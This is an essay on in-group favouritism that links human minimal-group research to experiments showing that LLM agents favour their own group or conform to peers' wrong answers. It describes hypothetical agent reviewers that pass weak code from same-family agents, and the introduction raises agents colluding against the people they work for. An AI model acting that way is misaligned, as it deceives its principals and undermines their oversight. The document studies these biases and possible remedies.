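# Shared identity and cross-cutting roles in teams of AI agents

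## Group bias, its proposed remedies and teams of AI agents

In-group favouritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group (the in-group) better than members of other groups (out-groups) because of their membership. Psychologists have tried for decades to weaken this bias by giving members of different groups a shared identity, bringing them into contact, and assigning roles that cut across group lines. Software developers now build teams of AI agents, programs that run on language models and exchange messages as they work, and these agents also favour their own group under some conditions. The psychologists' remedies are obvious ones to try, but they may fail because agents are not people. A shared identity could also work too well and do harm, because agents that treat one another as a single group might cooperate against the people they work for.

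### The minimal group experiment

Around 1970, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was competition over scarce things such as land, money or prizes. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, granted that this explanation had strong evidence. But Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether hostility remains when two groups have nothing to compete over. He concluded in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) that merely dividing people into groups is enough to cause discrimination.

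Others had come close to the same result. *Social Categorization and Prejudice* (Brown, 2011) describes a 1969 study in which Jaap Rabbie and Murray Horwitz randomly split Dutch schoolchildren who didn't know each other into a "green" and a "blue" group. Some of the children learned that a coin toss would decide which group got new transistor radios and which got nothing, and they rated members of their own group more favourably. Children who shared only a colour seemed to show no bias, so the experimenters concluded that a label alone has no effect. They later withdrew this conclusion, because the bias appeared when they added more children to the label-only condition.

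Tajfel's procedure removed still more. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how pupils aged 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen, or said which paintings they preferred out of some by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters assigned the pupils to groups at random, but told each one in private that the answers had decided his or her group. The pupils did not know who else was in their group, and they could not award money to themselves. Each was given a booklet of payment tables and chose one column in every table to set what two anonymous people would receive, such as "member 74 of Klee group" and "member 44 of Kandinsky group".

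One of the tables that Brown reprints has thirteen columns. Four of them are enough to show the choice that faced a pupil in the Kandinsky group:

| | Far left | Equal split | One step further | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky member (in-group) | 19 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Klee member (out-group) | 25 | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Total paid out | 44 | 26 | 23 | 8 |
| In-group lead | −6 | 0 | +1 | +6 |

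Each step to the right gives the in-group member 1 point less and the out-group member 2 points less. After *k* steps the total is 44 − 3*k* and the in-group member's lead is *k* − 6. A pupil who wanted the most points for the Kandinsky group, or the most from the experimenters overall, should choose the far-left column. The average choice lay between the equal split and the column next to it. A pupil who chose 12 and 11 put a fellow member 1 point ahead, but gave that member 7 points fewer than the far-left column would have, and 21 fewer to the two members combined.

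Fairness accounts for much of that sacrifice. Someone who cares only about equality also stops at 13 and 13, which already gives up 18 of the 21 points. To separate the motives, the experimenters showed every table at least twice, the second time with the group names swapped. In the swapped version, the far left column gives the in-group member 25 and the out-group member 19, so in-group profit, total payment and in-group lead are all highest there. A strict egalitarian picks 13 and 13 both times, so a gap between the two choices reveals favouritism. Researchers still turn such gaps into "pull scores", one for each motive, as in *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness*. In another of the original tables, the total was always 23 points, and the pupils favoured their own group while still giving some weight to fairness, awarding on average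 between 13 and 14 to the in-group member and 9 or 10 to the other.

Tajfel and his co-authors reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, the full 1971 paper, that the wish to make the difference between the groups as large as possible had the clearest effect on the awards, while the size of the joint total had no significant effect. In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel found the same favouritism when they told people that the groups had been chosen by chance, which rules out the explanation that people were simply rewarding others with similar tastes.

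The finding has held up well. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025), 1,850 people chose between a selfish and a generous division of points. The odds of a generous choice were about four and a half times as high when the other person belonged to the chooser's own group. The favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied considerably. The groups were a little more than minimal, because each participant had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues identify two things that reliably strengthen the bias, a more prominent group identity and reminders of norms such as loyalty or competition, while reminders of equality weaken it.

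### Why people do it

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to explain these results. People want to think well of themselves, and their self-image depends partly on the groups they belong to. They therefore want their groups to compare well with others, and in the minimal experiment they can compare groups only by money. This would explain why the pupils accepted less money for their own group in order to put it ahead of the other. According to the theory, this happens only if people have made the membership part of their self-image, the situation allows a comparison, and the other group seems worth comparing with.

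Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and others developed later, explains how people come to think as group members. Its central idea is depersonalization, in which people come to see themselves as interchangeable examples of a category rather than as separate individuals. Which category they use depends on the situation, so the same woman may think of herself as an engineer in the morning and as a Dane in the evening. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) treats the two theories as parts of one approach.

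The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues offered a rival explanation that does not involve self-esteem. They argued that people favour their group because they expects its members to favour them in return. In the usual experiment everyone gives and everyone receives, so each person's payment depends on what the others decide. A pupil may feel, without quite reasoning it out, that generosity inside the group will come back, even though the awards are anonymous and nobody can return the favour. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) tested this idea in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*. When participants handed out rewards knowing that their own reward did not depend on anyone else, the favouritism disappeared.

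*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes the dispute over ingroup favouritism as one between preferences and beliefs. The social identity view holds that membership changes how much a person cares about what others get, while the reciprocity view holds that it changes what a person expects others to do. The dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept it, should distinguish these views because the receiver cannot repay anything. Brent Simpson used games of this kind and found favouritism, which supports the preference account. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune replied with a variation, summarised in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*. The favouritism vanished when the receiver did not know which group the giver belonged to, which they took as a sign that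 givers care about their reputation inside the group.

The dispute between the two theories is unresolved. Tateishi and Imada (2026) review the recent experiments in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. They find consistent support for one half of the reciprocity account, that people expect more cooperation from their own group, but mixed evidence that people guard their reputation more carefully in front of that group. In *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, Makimura and Yamagishi repeated the 1993 test with groups whose members really interacted. Favouritism appeared even when the participants' own rewards did not depend on the others, which the experimenters say fits neither theory. This result deserves some weight here because teams that work together resemble those groups more than they resemble anonymous pupils with booklets.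 *I know you expect me to favor my ingroup* (2018) revives a further explanation, which Tajfel proposed in 1970 and then dropped. It proposes that people assume most groups expect loyalty and apply that rule to any new group they find themselves in.

### The proposed remedies

Psychologists have designed several remedies for group bias. To see how they differ, suppose two banks merge and the staff of each keep favouring their old colleagues.

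**Recategorization** means getting members of two groups to see themselves as one group. The staff come to think of themselves as employees of the new bank. This is a superordinate identity, one based on membership in a wider group that includes both smaller ones. The best-known theory of recategorization is Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common ingroup identity model.

**Decategorization**, by contrast, tries to draw attention away from group membership. The staff get to know one another as individuals, and each person's former employer stops mattering.

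With a **dual identity**, people still identify with the smaller group but also identify with the larger one. For example, an employee remains a proud veteran of the old bank and is also a member of the new one.

**Contact** means bringing the two groups together, usually for joint work. In his 1954 contact theory, Gordon Allport proposed that this should help under conditions such as equal status and common goals.

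**Cross-cutting roles** are roles that members of every group hold. If both old banks supply analysts and both supply auditors, then knowing where someone used to work does not reveal what they do now. Roles are aligned if all the auditors come from one bank and all the analysts from the other, so that every quarrel between analysts and auditors is also a quarrel between the old banks. Brown's reasoning for the remedy is that a category makes people exaggerate the differences between groups and overlook those within them. When two categories cross, the two distortions should at least partly cancel out.

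### What an agent team is

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding other parts. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts usually added: a profile that defines the agent's identity and role, a memory that gathers information across interactions, and a process of reasoning and reflection that combines the two with the current situation and saves its conclusions to memory. An agent team is several such agents that exchange messages or share an environment, such as a folder of code. Each agent has its own instructions and its own context, which is the text the model has before it at a given moment.

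Nearly all the information an agent has about its peers is text. They have names, logs record their earlier actions, and the agent's instructions may describe them. Message headers may give the sender, the role and sometimes the underlying model. Any of these sources can contain a group label, a visible tag such as a team name or model family that shows which group an agent belongs to. Writing style may also hint at group membership. A developer can delete or rewrite most of these labels in seconds, which a psychologist cannot do with a person's accent or skin colour.

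Developers build mixed teams for practical reasons. A cheap model can do the routine steps while an expensive one handles the hard ones. A reviewer from a different model family (the related models of one company) is less likely to miss the same errors as the agent whose work it checks. Some mixed teams are unplanned and form when agents from two organisations meet in a shared task. Roles differ because long tasks divide naturally into planning, writing, testing and reviewing, and because an agent's check of its own work is worth little.

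A team of six agents that writes software might have three agents from family A and three from family B. If all the A agents write code and all the B agents review it, role and family coincide, but if each family supplies both writers and reviewers, the roles cut across the families. Favouritism would then mean that an A reviewer approves weak code from an A writer and rejects good code from a B writer. This would harm the principal, the person or organisation the agents act for.

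### What "carries over" can mean

The claim that the psychology of groups carries over to AI agents may mean that agents show the same bias, that the bias has the same cause, or that the same remedy works. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

An experimenter can test agents for the same bias by giving them the payment tables and seeing whether they choose 12 and 11. The cause of that choice is harder to establish, because several different processes could lead to it. A model has learned from human writing, much of it about people who favour their own group, and the word "team" in its instructions may be enough to make it do the same. Or the model may treat the mention of groups as a hint that whoever wrote the instructions wants the groups to matter. Critics raised the same objection to the human experiments, and Tajfel and Turner answered it with participants'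 reports after the sessions, in which only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis. Agents might also favour their own group because they expect favours in return, as Yamagishi thought people do. Social identity theory is the hardest explanation to apply to agents, since it starts from a desire for self-esteem, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything of the kind.

A developer might try recategorization by giving all six agents a common team name. If the bias was a learned response to group words, the new name may displace the old labels, or the old labels may remain in the message headers and have the same effect as before. If the agents were following what looked like a hint, the name will help only to the extent that it looks like a newer and stronger hint. If they expected favours in return, the name should help when it leads them to expect favours from more agents,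 but a plain statement that no peer can return a favour might help more. The agents chose 12 and 11 in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from that choice which agents will respond to the new name. Showing the same bias is therefore poor evidence that the same remedy will work.

The success of a remedy also doesn't establish what caused the bias. Social identity theory and the reciprocity account both predict that recategorization, which gives people a wider shared identity, will reduce favouritism, the first because it changes whom they count as "us" and the second because it changes whom they expect help from. A remedy can also work on agents for reasons that have no human counterpart. For example, deleting a group label from every place where an agent could read it should end any bias that depends on the label, whatever process produced that bias. A remedy that works may be enough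 for a developer who only wants fair code reviews. Relying on it is riskier once the team changes, because a developer who doesn't know the cause cannot predict whether the remedy will still work with a new model, a new role or a longer memory.

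## Why AI agents favour their own group

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences such as "We are…" and found that many wrote more favourably about "us" than about "them" (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024). Completed sentences give little idea of how agents will treat one another at work, or why. Agents with a group label may treat fellow members well because they have acquired something like a group identity, or they may simply copy what they have seen their group do. If they are copying, they would favour the other side just as readily if their own group did. A shared team name is a promising remedy if identity is the cause, but if the cause is copying, a developer has to change what the agents see one another do.

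In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) argues that copying explains why AI agents favour their own group. The evidence comes from about 4,400 small simulated societies, run on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

### The point-sharing experiment

In the basic design, eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between another member of its own group and a member of the other group. Each agent has a log of the allocations it made or received, which gives the handle (A1 to A8) and group of everyone involved. After ten rounds, the log has about thirty entries.

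The agents then make a series of one-off decisions, again about one in-group and one out-group candidate. Each decision is a separate call to the model, so the agent has no memory of the others. Chen compares decisions that differ in a single respect, such as whether the agent sees its log, the group labels or the candidates' usual handles. Favouritism, *F*, is the in-group candidate's points minus the out-group candidate's, so a split of 7 and 3 gives *F* = 4. Two differences separate the label from the history:

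- label effect = *F* (labels shown, no log) − *F* (labels hidden, no log)
- history effect = *F* (labels shown, with log) − *F* (labels shown, no log)

The task has two versions. In the free version, the agent must give away all ten points, and the prompt states that the agent receives nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent may keep as many points as it likes. Every earlier minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find used a free version.

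### When giving is free, the label is enough

In the free version, the label alone made gpt-4.1-mini give the in-group candidate 6.23 points more than the other, a split of roughly eight to two. The log added only 0.42, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once the agent could keep points, the label effect fell to 1.84 and the history effect rose to 3.77. Other models changed in the same direction, apart from a few that showed no favouritism to begin with:

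| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The history effects in the free version are small partly because of a ceiling effect. If the label already leads agents to give nine points in ten to their in-group, the log can hardly raise that share.

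Chen also changed the free prompt one phrase at a time. With the original wording, more than half of the agents' splits were ten to nothing. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut that share to a quarter, and giving the agents the option to keep points cut it to zero. Chen thinks a free split invites the model to act out its group membership, which is close to the suspicion that a model treats any mention of groups as a hint about what the experimenter wants. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120B showed modest favouritism in a minimal-group task when the prompt named the experiment, but also refused to allocate points by group in 23.8% of cases. When the prompt gave it a personality, agreeable or disagreeable, it refused in only about 2%. A favouritism score that leaves out refusals therefore covers a different share of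 the responses in each condition.

Chen calls the large label effect mostly an artefact of the free task. That seems right as a claim about what agents are attached to, but the free task may be the more realistic one for developers. An agent gives up nothing when it approves a colleague's weak code or accepts a colleague's wrong answer. Much of the work in an agent team consists of favours like these, and a bare label had the most influence when favours required no sacrifice.

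### What the history adds

In the costly version, the history effect was positive on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and on 11 of them it was between about 3.5 and 8 points. The effect grew with the number of rounds. Two of the newer models, gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra, reached their maximum after two rounds, while several others were still rising after ten or twenty. The effect was weaker in larger groups. On gpt-4.1-mini, it fell from 5.95 points with two agents per group to 3.49 with nine.

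The effect also extended to newcomers, so an agent with no record can take on its group's reputation through its label. Chen added a line to the log saying that N1 (Square) and N2 (Circle) had joined and had not yet dealt with anyone. On gpt-4.1-mini, the log increased favouritism towards the newcomer with the agent's own label by 3.49 points, almost as much as towards familiar peers. The same 13 models carried their favouritism over to newcomers.

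These figures measure favouritism in points, not as a share of what the agent gives, so they can rise when an agent becomes more generous but no more partial. Suppose an agent keeps six of its ten points and splits the other four 3 to 1. Its favouritism is 2. If it later gives away all ten in the same proportion, its favouritism is 5. Agents did give more when they had a log. Without one, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, and with one they kept at most 2.8, on all but two models. Chen reports separately that a history also makes agents more generous, but this means that part of the measured history effect comes from generosity. The fall in the label effect has the same problem. In the trial that added the option to keep points, agents kept about four and the label effect was about 2.6, so the in-group candidate still received roughly 70% of what they gave away.

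### Names can stand in for labels

Some favouritism remains when the experimenter hides the group labels. The agent's log still records that A7 is Blue, so the agent can recognise A7 without a label. This is a simpler explanation than the lasting group bias that earlier researchers inferred. Chen tested it by leaving the log unchanged but presenting the same two candidates under new aliases. With labels hidden, favouritism then fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

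When the labels were visible, the new aliases made almost no difference on 11 of the 15 models. An agent evidently needs some way to connect a candidate with the record, and either a name or a label is enough.

### Histories written by the experimenter

The strongest evidence for copying comes from logs written by Chen rather than by the agents. In one script each group favours itself, in another everyone splits evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, each group favours itself, but the in-group candidate has always given the agent only 0 to 2 points, while the out-group candidate has given it 8 to 10. The agents then decided in the costly version with labels hidden. A negative number means they favoured the out-group candidate.

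| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
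| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

When the log showed their own group favouring the other group, agents on every model switched from favouring their own group to favouring the other one. Neither generosity nor memorised psychology can explain this switch. A model repeating Tajfel's results from memory would favour its own group whatever the log contained.

A more serious alternative explanation is that agents may be reciprocating the treatment they received rather than following a norm. An agent's log holds only what it gave and what it received, so an agent whose group favours the other side has also received less from its own group. One of Chen's controls helps separate the two explanations by using a log that shows only the agent's own past allocations. Nobody in that log has given the agent anything, yet 14 of the 18 models still favoured the in-group by 4.5 points or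 more. They were following their own precedent, which reciprocity does not explain. For gpt-6-astra, however, the agent's own past had almost no effect (0.23), while the behaviour of others had a large one (4.96). Chen calls this model a pure conformist, but a model that treated each peer as that peer had treated it would produce the same numbers.

The last column of the table covers cases where a candidate's personal record contradicts their group's. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured the stingy insider. When Chen displayed group labels in this test, gpt-4.1's score went from −1.6 to +0.5 and gpt-4o's from −1.3 to +1.4, so for these mid-sized models a visible label was enough to outweigh what the candidates had done.

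### Models that split evenly, and prompts that change the result

Three of the 18 models showed almost no favouritism in ordinary play. One, gpt-6-astra, split its points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. Chen attributes this to a self-fulfilling start, in which the agents opened with an even split and so never saw any other norm. The results from the scripted logs support this explanation, because the same model favoured its group by 5.61 points after reading that each group favours itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but mostly not favouritism towards its own, which suggests that its training left it with some resistance to favouring its own group.

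Both effects depend a good deal on how the prompt is worded. Chen tried four versions. In the free task, the wording changed the label effect by 3 to 5 points, and replacing "group" with "team" raised it to the maximum of 10 on gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra. This matters because developers would naturally use the word "team". In the costly task, a version in plain prose eliminated the history effect on gpt-4.1-mini, reducing it from 3.77 to −0.10. The history effect stayed above 2 under all four wordings on only nine models, and Chen limits the strong claim about history to those nine. The evidence on Claude is even more limited, because it repeats only six of the tests and leaves out the most capable Claude model.

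### Evidence that labels work without a record

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, interprets similar behaviour as group identity. The experiment ran twenty agents for 500 turns, using six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. At each turn, one agent met a random peer and chose among six actions, including a compliment, an offer to cooperate, a neutral greeting and a criticism. Trust between each pair started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed according to fixed rules. For example, a compliment raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, and a neutral greeting left it unchanged.

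Agents trusted their own group more when group labels were shown, by between 0.014 and 0.100. With labels hidden, average trust in the two groups differed by less than 0.008 on every model. In one run, an agent built on Qwen3-8B met a Tilon peer and then a peer from its own group, Kappa. It trusted both at exactly 0.50, but it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent. Criticism and gossip did not increase on any model, so an auditor who counted only hostile acts would miss the bias.

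Lee also recorded the reasons that agents gave. In these reasons, agents mentioned a group name in at most 1.1% of turns when labels were hidden, and in 6.9% to 30.5% when labels were shown. One Qwen3 agent explained a neutral greeting by writing, "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction". The prompt contained nothing about rivalry. The model presumably learned to associate groups with rivalry from human writing, which is roughly how Lee explains the bias.

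It is unclear how far this conflicts with the copying account. The labels clearly mattered, and the agents had little experience of one another to copy, since 500 turns among twenty agents come to fewer than three meetings per pair. But an agent gives nothing up by paying a compliment, and that is exactly where Chen's results suggest a label should have an effect. Lee also ran a version in which each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The trust gap was smaller on all six models, falling from 0.100 to 0.062 on Qwen3 and from 0.033 to 0.009 on Llama. This fits the idea that labels have less effect when agents must give something up to act on them, but the fit is imperfect because the Llama agents mostly paid compliments, which were not limited.

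Lee tried to rule out the possibility that agents were following a hint. In a further 360 simulations, Lee told them openly in the prompt that group cohesion could bring advantages and that competition mattered. This should have increased the bias if agents were following hints, but the bias shrank on four of the six models. The argument is weaker than it looks because three of those four models responded to the new prompt by complimenting nearly everyone, which left them almost no way to treat the groups differently.

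Agents can also favour similar peers when no groups are named. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, such as a software engineer, and had it answer a multiple-choice question. The agent then saw the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona (a data scientist, say) and one with a different persona (an artist), and answered again. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, GPT-4o agents that had first answered correctly switched to the similar peer's wrong answer more often than to the dissimilar peer's. The difference was 4.3 percentage points when the two peers' personas were almost equally similar to the agent's own, and 20.8 points when the gap in similarity was largest. In another test, where one peer was right, GPT-4o scored 87.0% at the largest gap when the similar peer had the correct answer and 58.0% when the dissimilar peer had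 it. Hiding the personas brought the bias close to zero.

The agents in this experiment had no shared history, so they had no group behaviour to copy. Simple majority-following doesn't explain the result either, because similar peers misled the agent more than dissimilar ones even when only one peer in four was similar. But a persona carries information that "Blue" does not. A software engineer has some reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question, and the prompt had told the model to be a software engineer. Lei and colleagues may therefore have measured a mixture of loyalty, role-play and sensible guesses about expertise. Of the three remedies they tested, the most effective was also the simplest, an instruction to judge each answer by its factual correctness and not by who gave it.

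Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, avoided the problem of expertise by including groups called only Blue and Green. They gave twelve open models questions along with the answers of seven peers, all wrong and identical. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. Averaged over three kinds of group, the rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. For the arbitrary colour groups, the out-group rate was only 4.2%. The effect was much stronger in people in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and his colleagues, where the rates were 32% without group labels, 58% with in-group peers and 8% with out-group peers.

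Dissent increased conformity in one case. When an out-group peer gave the correct answer against a wrong in-group majority, the models followed the majority more often, in 21.4% of trials. Asking them to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. The rates became 6.7% without labels, 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group one, and on average these differences were no longer statistically significant.

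### Identity or conformity?

The results of Soffer and colleagues make the contrast between identity and copying less sharp. An agent has to choose whose behaviour to copy, and a label can influence that choice even when the agent has no record to consult. The two explanations also overlap in people. According to self-categorization theory, people who see themselves as members of a group follow its norms, so identity theorists would expect an agent to copy its group.

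An acquired identity should also make those who identify more strongly with their group discriminate more. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a 1996 study in which André Gagnon and Richard Bourhis tested this prediction in people. They divided 94 students into groups by coin toss, and those who identified more with their group favoured it significantly more. Chen's agents often allocated points in ways that didn't match their stated sense of belonging. After a change of group, several models still said they preferred the old group but favoured the new one when allocating points. A member's cheating lowered most models' stated identification without changing how they treated the rest of the group. An identity should also make an agent want its own group to come out ahead, which is difficult to reconcile with agents that favoured the other group as soon as their own group did.

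For agents with a shared record, conformity is the better explanation, at least on the nine models where the history effect held under every wording. The response to a group label alone can be large when the giver gives up nothing by doing a favour, but it shrinks or disappears when the giver has to give something up or when the model reasons first. This response looks more like a habit picked up from human writing than an attachment to the group.

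"Conformity" may cover more than one process. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes following others because they are probably right from following them to fit in. Up to five of the six models it tested showed signs of both kinds. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model tested, but mostly towards answers close to the model's own. The effect was stronger in the setting about being right than in the one about fitting in. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that treats its group's behaviour as information about the right way to act might respond to a plain rule, while one that copies to fit in may keep copying until the group changes.

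### What each explanation predicts for the remedies

In the software team with three agents from model family A and three from family B, the log might show A reviewers passing code from A writers and rejecting code from B writers. If the cause is identity, a common team name should help as soon as the agents accept it, because the B agents become part of "us". If the cause is conformity, the agents will keep following the pattern in the old log, and the name will have little effect until that log changes. A common name is more likely to help in a new team with an empty log, or with newcomers whom the others know only by their label.

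Removing labels should help under both explanations. If the cause is conformity, though, it should help only if the agents also can't recognise one another by name, or if the log no longer shows which family each agent belongs to. Otherwise a reviewer that remembers A7 as a family A agent can still identify its family without a label.

Joint work could help or do harm. On an identity account, it should help when the agents come to see one another as individuals or as partners. On the conformity account, its effect depends on the reviews it produces, because the agents will copy a run of reviews across family lines whether those reviews are fair or biased. Roles that cut across the two families would matter for a similar reason. They would bring more agents into direct dealings with members of the other family, and the stronger models could then judge those members on their own records, without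 any agent's sense of being an A or a B having to weaken.

Because agents conform, developers could also reduce favouritism by writing a team's history in advance, which psychologists could not easily do with people. A log in which everyone splits evenly brought favouritism down to between 0 and 1.6 points on every model that Chen tested. A developer could easily start a team with a record of even-handed reviews. But most of the models learn favouritism from a log just as easily. A developer might test gpt-6-astra among fresh copies of itself and find no bias before putting it into a mixed team, and it could still begin to favour its own side after reading the log of a team that already does.

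## A shared identity among people: theory, experiments and replication

Giving the six coding agents a common team name would apply Gaertner and Dovidio's common ingroup identity model, which rests on experiments done with people in the 1980s and 1990s. A shared identity reduced favouritism in those experiments, but the name was usually combined with other measures, and people who shared little more than a name often behaved as before. Larger and more recent studies of prejudice have also found weaker effects than small studies did.

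### How the model works

Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues describe a chain of causes in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*. First, something in the situation draws attention to what people share, which may be an existing membership, such as a school, company or nation, or a new goal or common fate. People then change how they picture everyone present, whether as one group, two groups, two subgroups within a larger group, or separate individuals. That picture changes how they judge and treat one another. Contact between groups can also start this chain, especially if the groups cooperate. In *Intergroup Contact*, Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami list a stronger sense of common membership among the processes that may explain why contact reduces bias.

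In 1979 the psychologist Marilynn Brewer concluded from earlier experiments that bias often consists of thinking more highly of one's own group, rather than less highly of the other. If so, people who stop seeing groups altogether should become less biased because they like their former fellow members less. Replacing the two groups with a wider one should instead reduce bias by making people like the former outsiders more, since they are now fellow members. Recategorization thus uses in-group favouritism rather than removing it, and anyone outside the wider group may still be at a disadvantage.

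### The 1989 experiment

Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested both predictions on 360 students at the University of Delaware. Each session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. Every group chose a name and imagined that its plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January. It then had to agree on how to rank ten salvaged items, including a gun, a newspaper and a can of shortening, by their value for survival. Only then did the students learn that they would discuss the problem with another group. The experimenters arranged this meeting in one of three ways, with twenty sessions for each:

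| | One group | Two groups | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | Alternating around one table | Each group on its own side of the table | Six separate tables |
| Names | A new name for all six | The two old names | A nickname for each person |
| Task | Agree on one ranking | Explain each group's ranking | Explain one's own ranking |
| To qualify for a $10 lottery | Beat another group of six | Beat the other group of three | Beat the other five people |

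Afterwards, 72% of students in the one-group sessions said the meeting had felt like one group, and 80% in the two-groups sessions said it had felt like two. The students also rated one another from 1 to 7 on how likeable, honest, cooperative and valuable they had been. The averages were:

| | One group | Two groups | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original in-group | 5.71 | 5.80 | 5.39 |
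| Original out-group | 5.54 | 5.31 | 5.12 |
| Gap | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Both remedies reduced the gap, and the remaining gaps of 0.17 and 0.27 did not differ reliably in statistical terms. In the one-group sessions, students rated former outsiders 0.23 points higher than in the two-groups sessions and the original in-group only 0.09 lower. In the separate-individuals sessions, bias fell because students rated both groups lower, the original in-group by 0.41 points and the outsiders by 0.19.

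The students also said whom they would choose as leader if the emergency were real. Excluding votes for oneself, two of the five possible candidates came from the voter's original group, so unbiased voting would give those two 40% of the votes. They received 37% in the one-group sessions, 53% in the two-groups sessions and 54% in the separate-individuals sessions. Decategorization had brought the ratings closer together but left the votes about as biased as in the two-groups sessions. Gaertner and colleagues suggest that the students treated as separate individuals had never seen the outsiders work in a group and so felt safer with someone they had.

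The experiment cannot show which part of the treatment mattered. The one-group students had a new name, but they also sat together, cooperated and competed for a joint prize, and only they heard that they had won before they filled in the ratings. Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge this. As further evidence, they report that students in the one-group sessions who felt more strongly that they were one group rated the former outsiders higher. But the correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in those ratings.

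Two earlier experiments are better at isolating a single factor. In 1986, Gaertner and Dovidio let every pair of groups cooperate and changed only the seating. Students who sat in alternating places felt more like one group and showed less bias when voting for a leader. In 1978, Stephen Worchel and his colleagues found more bias between cooperating groups when their laboratory coats differed in colour than when they matched. The coats are perhaps the nearest human equivalent of a family name in a message header, and the different colours seem to have maintained the division between the groups while they worked together.

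### From ratings to behaviour

Rating someone more highly requires no sacrifice, so tests that ask people to do something are more useful. In a 1997 experiment that Dovidio and colleagues describe, students first worked in two small groups that supposedly differed in personality, and then met as one group or as two. Each student later heard a recording of someone who had been too ill to finish a project, and could offer to help by putting up posters. In the two-groups condition, students offered to put up an average of 4.83 posters for a member of their original group and 2.25 for an outsider. In the one-group condition, they offered to put up 3.08 and 3.92, respectively.

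This removed the bias, but the result fits the model less neatly than the ratings did. Help for outsiders rose by 1.67 posters, and help for the original in-group fell by 1.75. If the conditions had equal numbers of students, the average offer hardly changed, from 3.54 posters to 3.50, so the common identity moved help from one group to the other without adding any. That would be good enough for a developer who wants fair code reviews, but it gives no reason to expect the agents to help one another more.

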